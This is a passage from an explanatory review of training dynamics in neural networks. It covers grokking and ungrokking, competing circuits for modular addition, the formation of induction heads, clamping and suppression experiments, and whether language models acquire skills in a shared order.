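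The sudden jump was also compatible with a different account of training. Millidge had suggested in 2022 that a network that fits its training data drifts at random among the many solutions that do so, until it happens upon one that generalises. This would produce a long wait followed by an abrupt improvement. But the progress measures detected gradual growth in the right mechanism over thousands of steps before the jump, which random drift would not produce. They could therefore distinguish between the explanations when the learning curve could not, but only because someone had already identified the mechanism.

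### Two circuits in competition

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network keeps changing after it answers its training pairs correctly because two kinds of circuit compete within it. A memorising circuit handles only the training examples, while a generalising circuit also handles unseen ones. Both can lower the training loss, but they differ in efficiency, meaning how high a score they can give the right answer for a given total size of weights.

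Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty, (α/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. The ordinary loss never reaches zero, so larger weights can always reduce it further by making answers more confident, but they also increase the penalty. Suppose a memorising circuit needs weights with ‖θ‖ = 2 to produce certain scores, and a generalising circuit needs only ‖θ‖ = 1 to produce the same scores. Their penalties are 2α and 0.5α, so shifting weight from the first circuit to the second lowers the total loss even if no answer to a training example changes.

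Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn. To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a toy model from two fixed lookup tables, one for each kind of circuit, and trained only the strength of each. They made each strength a product of two weights, as in deep linear networks, where this produces slow starts, and gave the generalising table a much smaller starting weight. The toy model grokked, but not when they made the two tables equally fast to learn or made the generalising one less efficient.

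A toy model built to reproduce a known curve only weakly supports an explanation, because a rival explanation could be built to reproduce the curve too. Varma and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of their explanation that nobody had observed. A memorising circuit has more to store with each new training example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already handles the new example, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical training set size, the two should be equally efficient.

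They tested this on networks that contained, as far as possible, only one kind of circuit. To force memorisation, they gave the training pairs random answers. To get generalisation, they used large training sets and kept only the networks in which trigonometric terms made up more than 95% of the size of the scores. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, and the generalising networks did not. But the results varied a good deal between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

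The boldest prediction was that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it was trained further on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorisation would then be more efficient. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They also predicted that it would set in sharply around the critical size, and that the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay. Changing that strength alters the penalty on both circuits alike, so it shouldn't affect which one is more efficient.

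Researchers trained networks on all the pairs of numbers modulo 113 until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect called ungrokking. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Similar collapses occurred in many of nine further tasks. Learning from new examples often makes networks forget old skills, but it can't explain this collapse, because the researchers only removed examples and the networks already answered the remaining ones correctly. Random drift might account for some loss of generalisation, but it gives no obvious reason for a sharp threshold that barely moves when weight decay changes. Ungrokking is therefore much better evidence for the theory than the original curve was.

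Their other new prediction was a weaker test, because the theory allows two outcomes near the critical size. A network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, or it might end up with just one of them. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Many others generalised only partly for millions of steps before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues speculate that these networks learned a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last, but did not look for these circuits.

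The critical size also depended on a network's training history. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with around 2,000 training pairs. Networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% only when the training set was reduced to 800 to 1,000 pairs. Two networks training on the same 1,500 pairs could therefore end up with different solutions because one had earlier trained on the full set. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

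The theory has larger gaps. It relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues had observed grokking without it. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they removed weight decay without replacing it, though some networks grokked when they used dropout instead. The theory also assumes that the generalising circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues explain why this circuit replaces the earlier one, but list the reason it is slower to learn as an open question.

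The evidence is also weaker for the memorising circuit, because nobody has worked out its algorithm. Varma and colleagues treated whatever the trigonometric formula did not explain as memorisation, and they warn that this tends to overstate the generalising circuit and understate the memorising one. In one run they examined closely, both circuits' scores for the right answer rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the weights shrank overall, so at first the network was becoming more efficient rather than replacing one circuit with the other.

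The argument does not depend on trigonometry. Any general method that competes with a less efficient memorising one should behave the same way, and the collapses in other tasks support this. Ungrokking is good evidence that a network contains two competing solutions of different efficiency, but it does not show what the general solution is.

### The Clock and the Pizza during training

Researchers still disagree about how networks generally do modular addition. Zhong and colleagues accept that networks with ordinary attention use the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock. But they argue that networks with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, use a different algorithm called the Pizza, which works from midpoints.

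The progress measures could not have distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. The Pizza's score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages about 0.64 over all pairs. Restricted loss keeps only what varies with a + b, so in a Pizza network it would keep 0.64 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score on a smaller scale. Restricted loss would therefore fall as either algorithm formed. The fit to the finished network is more informative. In theory, the Clock's formula can explain at most about 81% of the variation in a pure Pizza's scores. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, it explained about 75% for each circle, while the Pizza's formula explained about 99%. Nanda and colleagues reported that the Clock's formula explained 95% in their own network, which favours that formula there because 95% is above the 81% limit.

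Zhong and colleagues did not compare the learning curves of the Pizza and Clock networks. They trained on 80% of the pairs modulo 59 to speed up training, which would have made a long delay unlikely anyway. They checked how similarly the two numbers affect the scores, and also sorted the finished networks by distance irrelevance, which is close to 0 if the score of the right answer depends mostly on the difference between the two numbers, as in the Pizza, and close to 1 if it hardly does. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network.

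The researchers then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks the change came at a larger share. But the architecture did not completely determine the algorithm. After several attempts, the researchers obtained a wide network with fully ordinary attention that scored 0.156, well within the Pizza's range. To test whether the two algorithms are learned differently, a researcher could compare such a network with a Clock of the same width, trained on the same pairs. Plotting accuracy separately for each difference between the numbers would be more useful than the overall curve, because nearly opposite pairs should be harder for a Pizza.

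Zhong and colleagues examine training in two appendices. In one, a network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which gradually dissolved. Anyone who assumed that the early algorithm would last would have been wrong about the finished network. The other appendix gives some support to their conjecture that a Pizza network's extra circles matter more early in training. In a network trained for 600 steps, removing one extra circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In their finished Pizza network, removing all the extra circles lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Each observation comes from a single network, so they show that such changes can happen but give little evidence of how often they do.

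Some networks may also use algorithms other than these two candidates. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks, and about 12% or fewer of the deeper ones, passed a strict test of whether the numbers lie on circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later work. Nanda and colleagues, using looser criteria, found some version of the trigonometric algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay.

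Later research questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* re-examined Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network and found a group of neurons with a frequency of 15. Their responses peak 15 times across the 59 numbers, or about every four numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the number four above it and the number four below it. The groups in a Clock network showed the same kind of pattern. The paper therefore treats the Clock and the Pizza as one abstract algorithm, although it describes low-level differences between them.

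Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who argue that even the representations are equivalent, also used topology, the mathematics of properties that stretching and bending don't change, to compare hundreds of circuits. Their result is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of two networks. But networks that form the same shape in a hidden layer can read it out differently, so they may still have different scores.

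This dispute affects how to interpret the training record. If the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms, the network whose Pizza-like pattern disappeared switched from one to the other partway through training. If they are one algorithm, the network only changed how strongly its scores depended on the difference between the two numbers. The checkpoints are the same in either case, and choosing between these descriptions requires analyzing the network's internals before and after the change.

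## If a circuit and an ability appear together, does the circuit cause the ability?

Nanda and colleagues knew most of the algorithm in the arithmetic networks before they tracked how it formed. Nobody has such a complete account of a large language model. Researchers often know only that a circuit formed at about the same time as the model gained an ability, not whether the circuit produced the ability. They have studied this question most closely for induction heads.

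### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B. An induction head raises the probability that the next token is C, because C followed B last time. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The vector at the third position then contains both "C" and "came after B". At the second B, the induction head attends to the third position because it is marked "came after B", and copies C from it. The letters can stand for any tokens, so the model can continue a sequence that never appeared in its training data.

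Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token last time and raise that token's probability. This definition doesn't specify the mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

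"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning any improvement in prediction from having more earlier text. The score for this is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the loss was lower at the 500th token by less than 0.15 nats early in training and by about 0.4 nats later. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Nearly all of the change in the score came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the score then stayed almost constant.

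Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also briefly fell more steeply than just before or after, which left a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, in which a previous-token head cannot feed into an induction head, had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found much the same pattern in models of every size with more than one layer.

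They also compared predictions for single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. During the window, the model got much better at completing "Dursleys", a name it had already met several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new error is more informative than the improvement, because many changes could help a model predict repeated names, but fewer would make it worse where copying gives the wrong answer.

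### What shared timing leaves open

Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, so they are almost certainly connected. But the circuit need not cause the ability. The model might learn at this point how to pass information from one layer to the next, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Other heads that combine information across layers may form in the same period, and larger models have more room for them.

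The ability could also help produce the circuit. A model might first learn to favour any word that has already appeared in the text. Training might then strengthen the heads that pick out the right one. In that case, induction heads would be a result of the model's early use of context as well as a cause of its later improvement.

The evidence on timing is also coarse for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, but saved the larger ones only each time the number of steps doubled. The larger models with up to 16 layers have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these is inside the window, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

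Ablation gives more direct evidence. In Olsson and colleagues' ablations of small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They consider their ablations only suggestive for models that also have MLPs, because in-context learning could arise from interactions between MLPs and heads. They did not ablate the full-scale models.

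An ablation at the end of training shows that the finished model depends on a part. It does not show that the part caused the ability to appear, since the part may have replaced another that first produced it. A part may also matter early in training and later become unnecessary. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from small two-layer networks. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

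Researchers have to change how a part of the network forms to find out whether its growth determined when the ability appeared. Even ablating the part at every checkpoint does not show this.

### Making induction easier to learn

Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the architecture. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key that a head compares with its query reflects only the token at the key's own position, so the head can search for an earlier B but not for a token that came after B. The researchers replaced each key with a mixture of two:

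σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, kⱼ₋₁ is the key one position earlier, and σ converts the number α into a proportion between 0 and 1. The model learns a separate α for each head. If the proportion is close to 1, the head works as usual. If it is close to 0, the third position in A B C A B, which holds C, has the key for B. The query from the second B then matches that position, so the head can copy C without help from another layer.

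The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer models with these "smeared keys" and compared them with ordinary models trained in the same way. The one-layer model went through the abrupt change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. In the two-layer model, the change came earlier than in the ordinary one.

This is hard to explain if in-context learning simply improves at a fixed point in training. It also counts against the idea that the improvement requires a general ability to combine attention layers, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer. But smeared keys let any head take the previous token into account when it selects a position, so the change may have helped mechanisms other than induction. The experiment shows that access to the previous token was what one-layer models lacked, and induction is the most obvious use for it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction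 heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They warn that large models may have further mechanisms, or replace this one later in training.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues intervened on the circuit itself. They showed their networks two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matched one of them. The network had to give the matching picture's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character. Accuracy first settled at about 50%, because the network had learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, and accuracy then rose sharply to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

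All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% both with the strongest head removed and with only that head left. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so someone who ablated the heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that seven of them contributed nothing. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. These networks learned the task whichever head was active, but later than the full network did. The extra heads speed up learning, although no particular head is necessary.

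Difficulty alone did not determine the order in which the heads emerged. The head that learned fastest by itself also emerged first in the full network, but the second to emerge was the third slowest by itself.

The heads' contributions roughly add up, but a sum of gradual contributions is also gradual, so this doesn't explain why accuracy rises so suddenly. Singh and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to the way steps within the circuit depend on each other. The network has to find the right label and copy it to the output, and neither step is useful without the other. They illustrate this with a simplified model that multiplies three learned quantities, a, b and c.

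If a, b and c are single numbers and the target for their product is 1, then a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc), as in a linear network with three layers of weights. If all three start at 0.1, the product takes about 9.1 to reach 0.5, in the time units of the linear theory with τ = 1, and stays below 0.05 for the first 80% of that time. If we hold c at 1 from the start, the product reaches 0.5 in 2.3. If we hold both b and c at 1, it does so in 0.6, and a grows without a plateau.

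Singh and colleagues used the same idea to study the steps of the real circuit separately. In a network with one active second-layer head, they held some steps at their ideal values throughout training and let the network learn the rest. They call this method clamping. "Matching" means comparing the current picture with the record that the first layer left at each label.

| Held at its ideal value | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
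|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where one previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
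| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The researchers concluded that three parts together produce the sudden change, and that each forms smoothly when the others are in place. Which part causes a delay depends on the data. When they used more kinds of character, matching took longer, which delayed the whole circuit, but copying was unaffected. When they used more labels, copying took much longer but matching did not. Most earlier work had focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

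Measurements on ordinary checkpoints would have missed some of this. When Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint of a normal run perfect matching and measured the loss, copying also seemed to form suddenly. This may be because, as in the simplified model, the correction that a receives is multiplied by b and c, so even a part that is easy to learn may not grow until the others do. The progress measures for modular addition also cannot show what delayed a mechanism.

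Clamping has its own difficulties. The researchers supplied ideal parts, which may differ from the ones a network would learn. Their version of the first-layer step also separated signals that normally share one vector, which made the remaining task a little easier. When they fixed the attention of all the first-layer heads instead of just one, learning became much slower. They suspect that some of those heads normally help with copying, so the intervention may have damaged one part of the circuit while supplying another.

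### Recalling facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a similar method. They trained eight-layer transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on new wordings, so a model could not do well by memorising sentences.

The models first learned how common each answer was overall, for example how many people were born in Shanghai. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible for a model that knows nothing about particular people. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

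Earlier work on similar tasks had described a recall circuit in which early attention gathers the parts of a person's name, MLPs use the name to look up facts, and later attention brings the relevant fact to where the model uses it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that learning stalls while the later attention is missing, because the correction for a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name. Saphra and Lopez had considered a similar obstacle in their experiment with planted phrases.

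To test this, they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing each one's attention patterns throughout training with those from one of the checkpoints. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster the new model learned. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they focused on words such as "born" and neglected the name.

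A model may need to read several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person, but this cannot fully explain the plateau. Although the plateau's length fits this explanation well, the new model also had to learn about each person from scratch, and it did so without a plateau. The need for repeated reading may still be part of why good attention patterns take so long to form.

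The experiment is strong evidence that attention was holding learning back, but it replaced all the attention patterns at once, so it does not show which circuit mattered. Zucchet and colleagues support their choice of circuit by showing that attention to the name, at the point where the model must give the fact, rose throughout the plateau, but this support still rests on timing. They also found the same three phases in recurrent networks, so a plateau alone does not indicate an attention circuit.

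### Preventing a structure from forming

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tried the opposite intervention in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, suppressing a structure during training. Their experiment tests the kind of developmental claim that Saphra, one of the researchers, had argued for. They trained versions of BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides.

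Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with its adjective and another with its verb. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the best head for each type of relation and counted how often the word it attended to most was the correct grammatical partner.

This measure jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss, then levelled off. While the loss was still falling, the models began to improve quickly on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher probability than "These patients do respect himself". The two jumps came in the same order in all three runs, and both were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures instead of right-or-wrong scoring.

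The attention structure appeared first, so better grammar probably didn't cause it, but some other change could have caused both, with grammar taking longer to improve. Comparing 25 finished BERT models trained with different seeds didn't settle the question. Those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar, but all 25 may have had enough of the structure for the differences not to matter.

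Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatical partners. Reversing the term's sign rewarded this attention instead. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Other language tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
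| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty in place throughout, the models never showed the sharp improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, although they accept that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of it. The results support a weaker claim, because the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5 on the grammar test. Rewarding the structure lowered the loss early on but didn't improve the final grammar score, and it made the models much worse at everything else.

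The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Grammatical partners are often next to each other, as "ugly" and "nests" are, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that the penalised models relied less on nearby words, and they acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated would help to distinguish these explanations. Their best evidence for a specific link is that when they changed when the structure formed, grammar still improved after it.

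A model penalized throughout training is also limited as evidence because the structure is still missing when the researchers test it. Poor grammar could mean that the model needs the structure either to learn grammar or to use what it has learned. Runs in which the researchers lifted the penalty partway through training distinguish between these explanations. When they lifted it after 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual. Overall performance improved slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant in longer runs.

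When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty on syntactic attention much later, the jump in syntactic attention no longer occurred. By then, the models had gone through a different sudden improvement, at around step 6,000. The researchers argue that these models had learned to rely on the meaning of more distant words, and that this strategy competes with syntactic attention. The missing jump did only limited damage, so good performance does not depend entirely on it. Models did worst on every measure when the researchers lifted the penalty during the improvement at around step 6,000. What a model learns early can therefore affect which structures form later, but a poor result may also come from disturbing training at a bad moment.

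### Matching the experiment to the claim

To claim that a finished model uses a circuit, a researcher needs to ablate parts of that model, preferably in groups as well as one at a time, but doesn't need its training history. To claim that the circuit's slow growth delayed an ability, the researcher needs to supply the circuit early and check that the ability appears sooner, as Singh and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues did. To claim that the ability cannot develop without the circuit, the researcher must keep the circuit from forming and give the model time to find another method. An architectural change such as smeared keys can show that a missing capacity was the obstacle, but not that the model used the new capacity only for that circuit.

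These interventions all used fairly small models. Singh and colleagues could train a network in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and the transformers that Zucchet and colleagues used had 44 million parameters outside their embeddings. For models with billions of parameters, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on examples and on the fact that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random strings also helped with translation between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in a pattern-matching task. These examples make it plausible that induction plays a wider role, but they do not show how much of the model's in-context learning it accounts for.

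Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across model sizes and checkpoints, a result that Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite in their 2026 argument for studying training. This is a reason to expect causal results from small models to carry over to larger ones, but it doesn't test whether they do. Testing that wouldn't require a full training run. Induction heads form within the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training, so a researcher could start from a checkpoint just before they form and train two copies through that period, blocking induction heads in only one.

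## Does the order in which language models acquire skills show how the skills are built?

Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model with one part held fixed, as Singh and colleagues did with their small networks. But they can test checkpoints that others have saved and record when each skill appears. If models always learn to turn "run" into "running" before they can turn it into "RUNNING", they may build the second skill from the first, though the order alone doesn't prove it.

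In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues propose that different models acquire skills in much the same order, and that they learn a skill that combines simpler ones after learning the simpler ones. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis because the order resembles a curriculum, though nobody planned it.

### An order that many models share

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, giving a plural or naming a country's capital. They also wrote 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones. One is to give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, and another is to give the English translation of a Spanish word spelled backwards. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

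They ran these tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The paper's text lists nine models, but its correlation table includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, and the 45 pairs the paper reports require ten models.

They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, 80% in the main comparison. They ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model, then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came early, followed by changing the case of letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. Most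 of the composites came late.

The evidence that composite skills emerge after their components is more mixed. In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues examined, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both, so the proposed order failed in 29% of cases. They also counted it as a success when a composite emerged at the same checkpoint as its components, which can easily happen when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

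All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve giving a first letter. In the example prompts, the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the step the composites needed, which could explain the order.

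### How the threshold affects the order

Any statement that one skill came before another depends on a rule for deciding when a skill has arrived. Suppose accuracy on two skills rises over training time t as

A(t) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t))  and  B(t) = 0.95(1 − e^(−t/1.5)).

Skill A levels off at 60% accuracy and skill B at 95%. B's accuracy is higher throughout, but A approaches its own ceiling sooner, so the same learning curves can give different orders depending on how emergence is defined. If a skill emerges when it reaches 50% accuracy, B comes first, at t = 1.12, and A follows at t = 1.79. If it emerges when it gets halfway to its own ceiling, A comes first, at t = 0.69, and B follows at t = 1.04. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, B emerges at t = 2.77 and A never does.

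The choice of rule greatly affected Liu and colleagues' results. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison for nine models with two kinds of threshold, one fixed and one relative to the best accuracy each model reached on the task.

| When a skill counts as acquired | Mean rank correlation | Range over 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy passes 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
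| Accuracy reaches half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of its own low best score very early, without being able to do the task. They think a fixed threshold marks when a computation starts to work, and plausibly when a circuit forms. The claim about computation is reasonable, but the arithmetic networks give a reason to doubt the one about circuits. In those networks, the trigonometric circuit was forming for thousands of steps before accuracy on new pairs improved, so when accuracy passes a threshold can be a poor guide to when a circuit formed.

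The way Liu and colleagues handled unlearned tasks may also explain part of the difference. They placed all the tasks on which a model never passed the threshold in a tie at the end of its order, so two models agree about every task that neither learns. If two models failed on the same 30 of 90 tasks and learned the other 60 in completely unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69. This example is hypothetical, but accuracy on composites that involve reversing a word did usually stay at zero throughout training. Relative thresholds produce fewer such ties, because a skill that never gets beyond 10% accuracy still counts as having emerged when it passes 5%. Recomputing the correlations for only the tasks that both models learn would show how much of the agreement concerns the order of learning.

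### Why components would come first anyway

Components would tend to be learned before composites even if the composites made no use of them, so the order alone doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it is "driven by concrete compositions". They themselves say that their lists of components describe how they designed the tasks, not what happens inside the models.

One reason is that a composite answer can be wrong in more ways. "RUNNING" is correct only if both the ending and the capitals are correct. If a model gets each part right 85% of the time, independently of the other, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on both simple tasks but fails it on the composite. This could happen even if the model had learned the capitalised forms separately, with their own circuit, because it would still have to get both parts right.

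The number of tokens in an answer has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities only seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, because researchers score them by rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. The same applies during training. Suppose the chance of getting any one token right rises with training time t as 1 − e^(−t). A one-token answer reaches 80% accuracy at t = 1.61. A five-token answer reaches it only at t = 3.13, when each token is right about 95.6% of the time. A word in capitals often takes more tokens than the same word in lower case, so a model could seem to learn the capitalised word later even if it predicts each token of both equally well.

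Frequency in the training text is another reason, because words in capitals are rarer than words in lower case, and models learn common things sooner. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Chang and Bergen compared when models and children learn words, and found that frequency mattered far more for models than for children. In the million-token study that Barez and colleagues cite, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) found that models learned more frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them.

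The complexity of a pattern also affects when a network learns it. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* presents evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. In language, the simplest statistic is how often each word occurs, followed by how often each pair of words occurs together. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, which found this progression in models with different architectures, sizes and training data. Different collections of text share many common words and patterns, which could lead models to learn in the same order even if their internal mechanisms had little in common.

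The quantization hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts that a model will acquire skills in a stable order even if no skill depends on another. Under this hypothesis, the model learns many separate skills, starting with those that lower its loss most. Liu and colleagues note that the theory usually treats the skills as independent. It has also been proven that deep linear networks learn their modes in a stable order, although the modes do not interact.

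A component is therefore likely to emerge before a composite whether or not the composite uses it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An exception to the order can be more informative, because a model that reliably does a composite task while failing at the component in exactly the same format cannot be using a working version of that component. The 22 exceptions could be stronger evidence than the 54 successes, provided the tests of components and composites were equally demanding. Liu and colleagues also cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that language models process some compositional tasks through the intermediate step and others directly.

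Comparing training runs would give a better test that still uses only checkpoints. Suppose one of the ten PolyPythias runs of the same model size learns plurals unusually late. If learning plurals in capitals depends on learning plurals first, that run should learn both late, but learn an unrelated skill of similar difficulty at the usual time. Frequency and scoring could not explain this pattern, since they are the same in every run. The two delays could still have a common cause, such as the run being slow to learn everything to do with word endings.

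### Predicting one learning curve from others

For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity at the last position before its answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. Researchers call this average a function vector, because adding it to a model's activity can make the model perform the task without examples. They then predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

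The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This score measures how similar the curves are in shape but ignores any constant gap between them. On average, the predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points.

The gap matters when the prediction uses only the simple tasks. With this restriction, the squared correlation for the largest OLMo model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error rose from 10 to 24 percentage points. The error rose for every model, by an average of 13.5 points. The curves of the simple tasks therefore predict roughly when a composite will improve, but not how well the model will perform on it. Success on composites seems to depend partly on something that composites share and their parts lack.

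Predictions from all the tasks may have worked well partly because some tasks are near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues' best example is translating French into English in capitals, with a squared correlation of 0.99, but the task list also includes translating Spanish into English in capitals and French into English in lower case. Such tasks could develop together because they share a circuit or because similar text teaches them all, and neither explanation requires one task to build on another. The method also needs some correct answers to compute a function vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill it already has to some degree but cannot forecast a skill that has not appeared.

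### Withholding the component

Liu and colleagues mention a directly testable definition of dependence from *Skill-it!* (Mayee Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which skill B depends on skill A if training on data for A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. Testing this requires changing the training data. Biderman and colleagues (2026) recommend varying the training conditions across runs as well as following a single run step by step. They cite several findings that models can systematically combine concepts only if those concepts appeared in varied contexts during training.

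The most detailed experiments of this kind come from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained transformers to predict the next move in chess games, and withheld training on the skill of getting out of check. The models still read every move, but some or all of the replies to check did not count towards the loss. This affected about 7% of positions.

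Removing training data also slows a model's learning in general, so the experiment compared models that had the same loss on all other positions. A model trained with only 10% of the in-check moves had to reach a loss 0.40 nats lower before it escaped check as well as a model trained on all the data. Removing the same share of moves at random caused no such delay.

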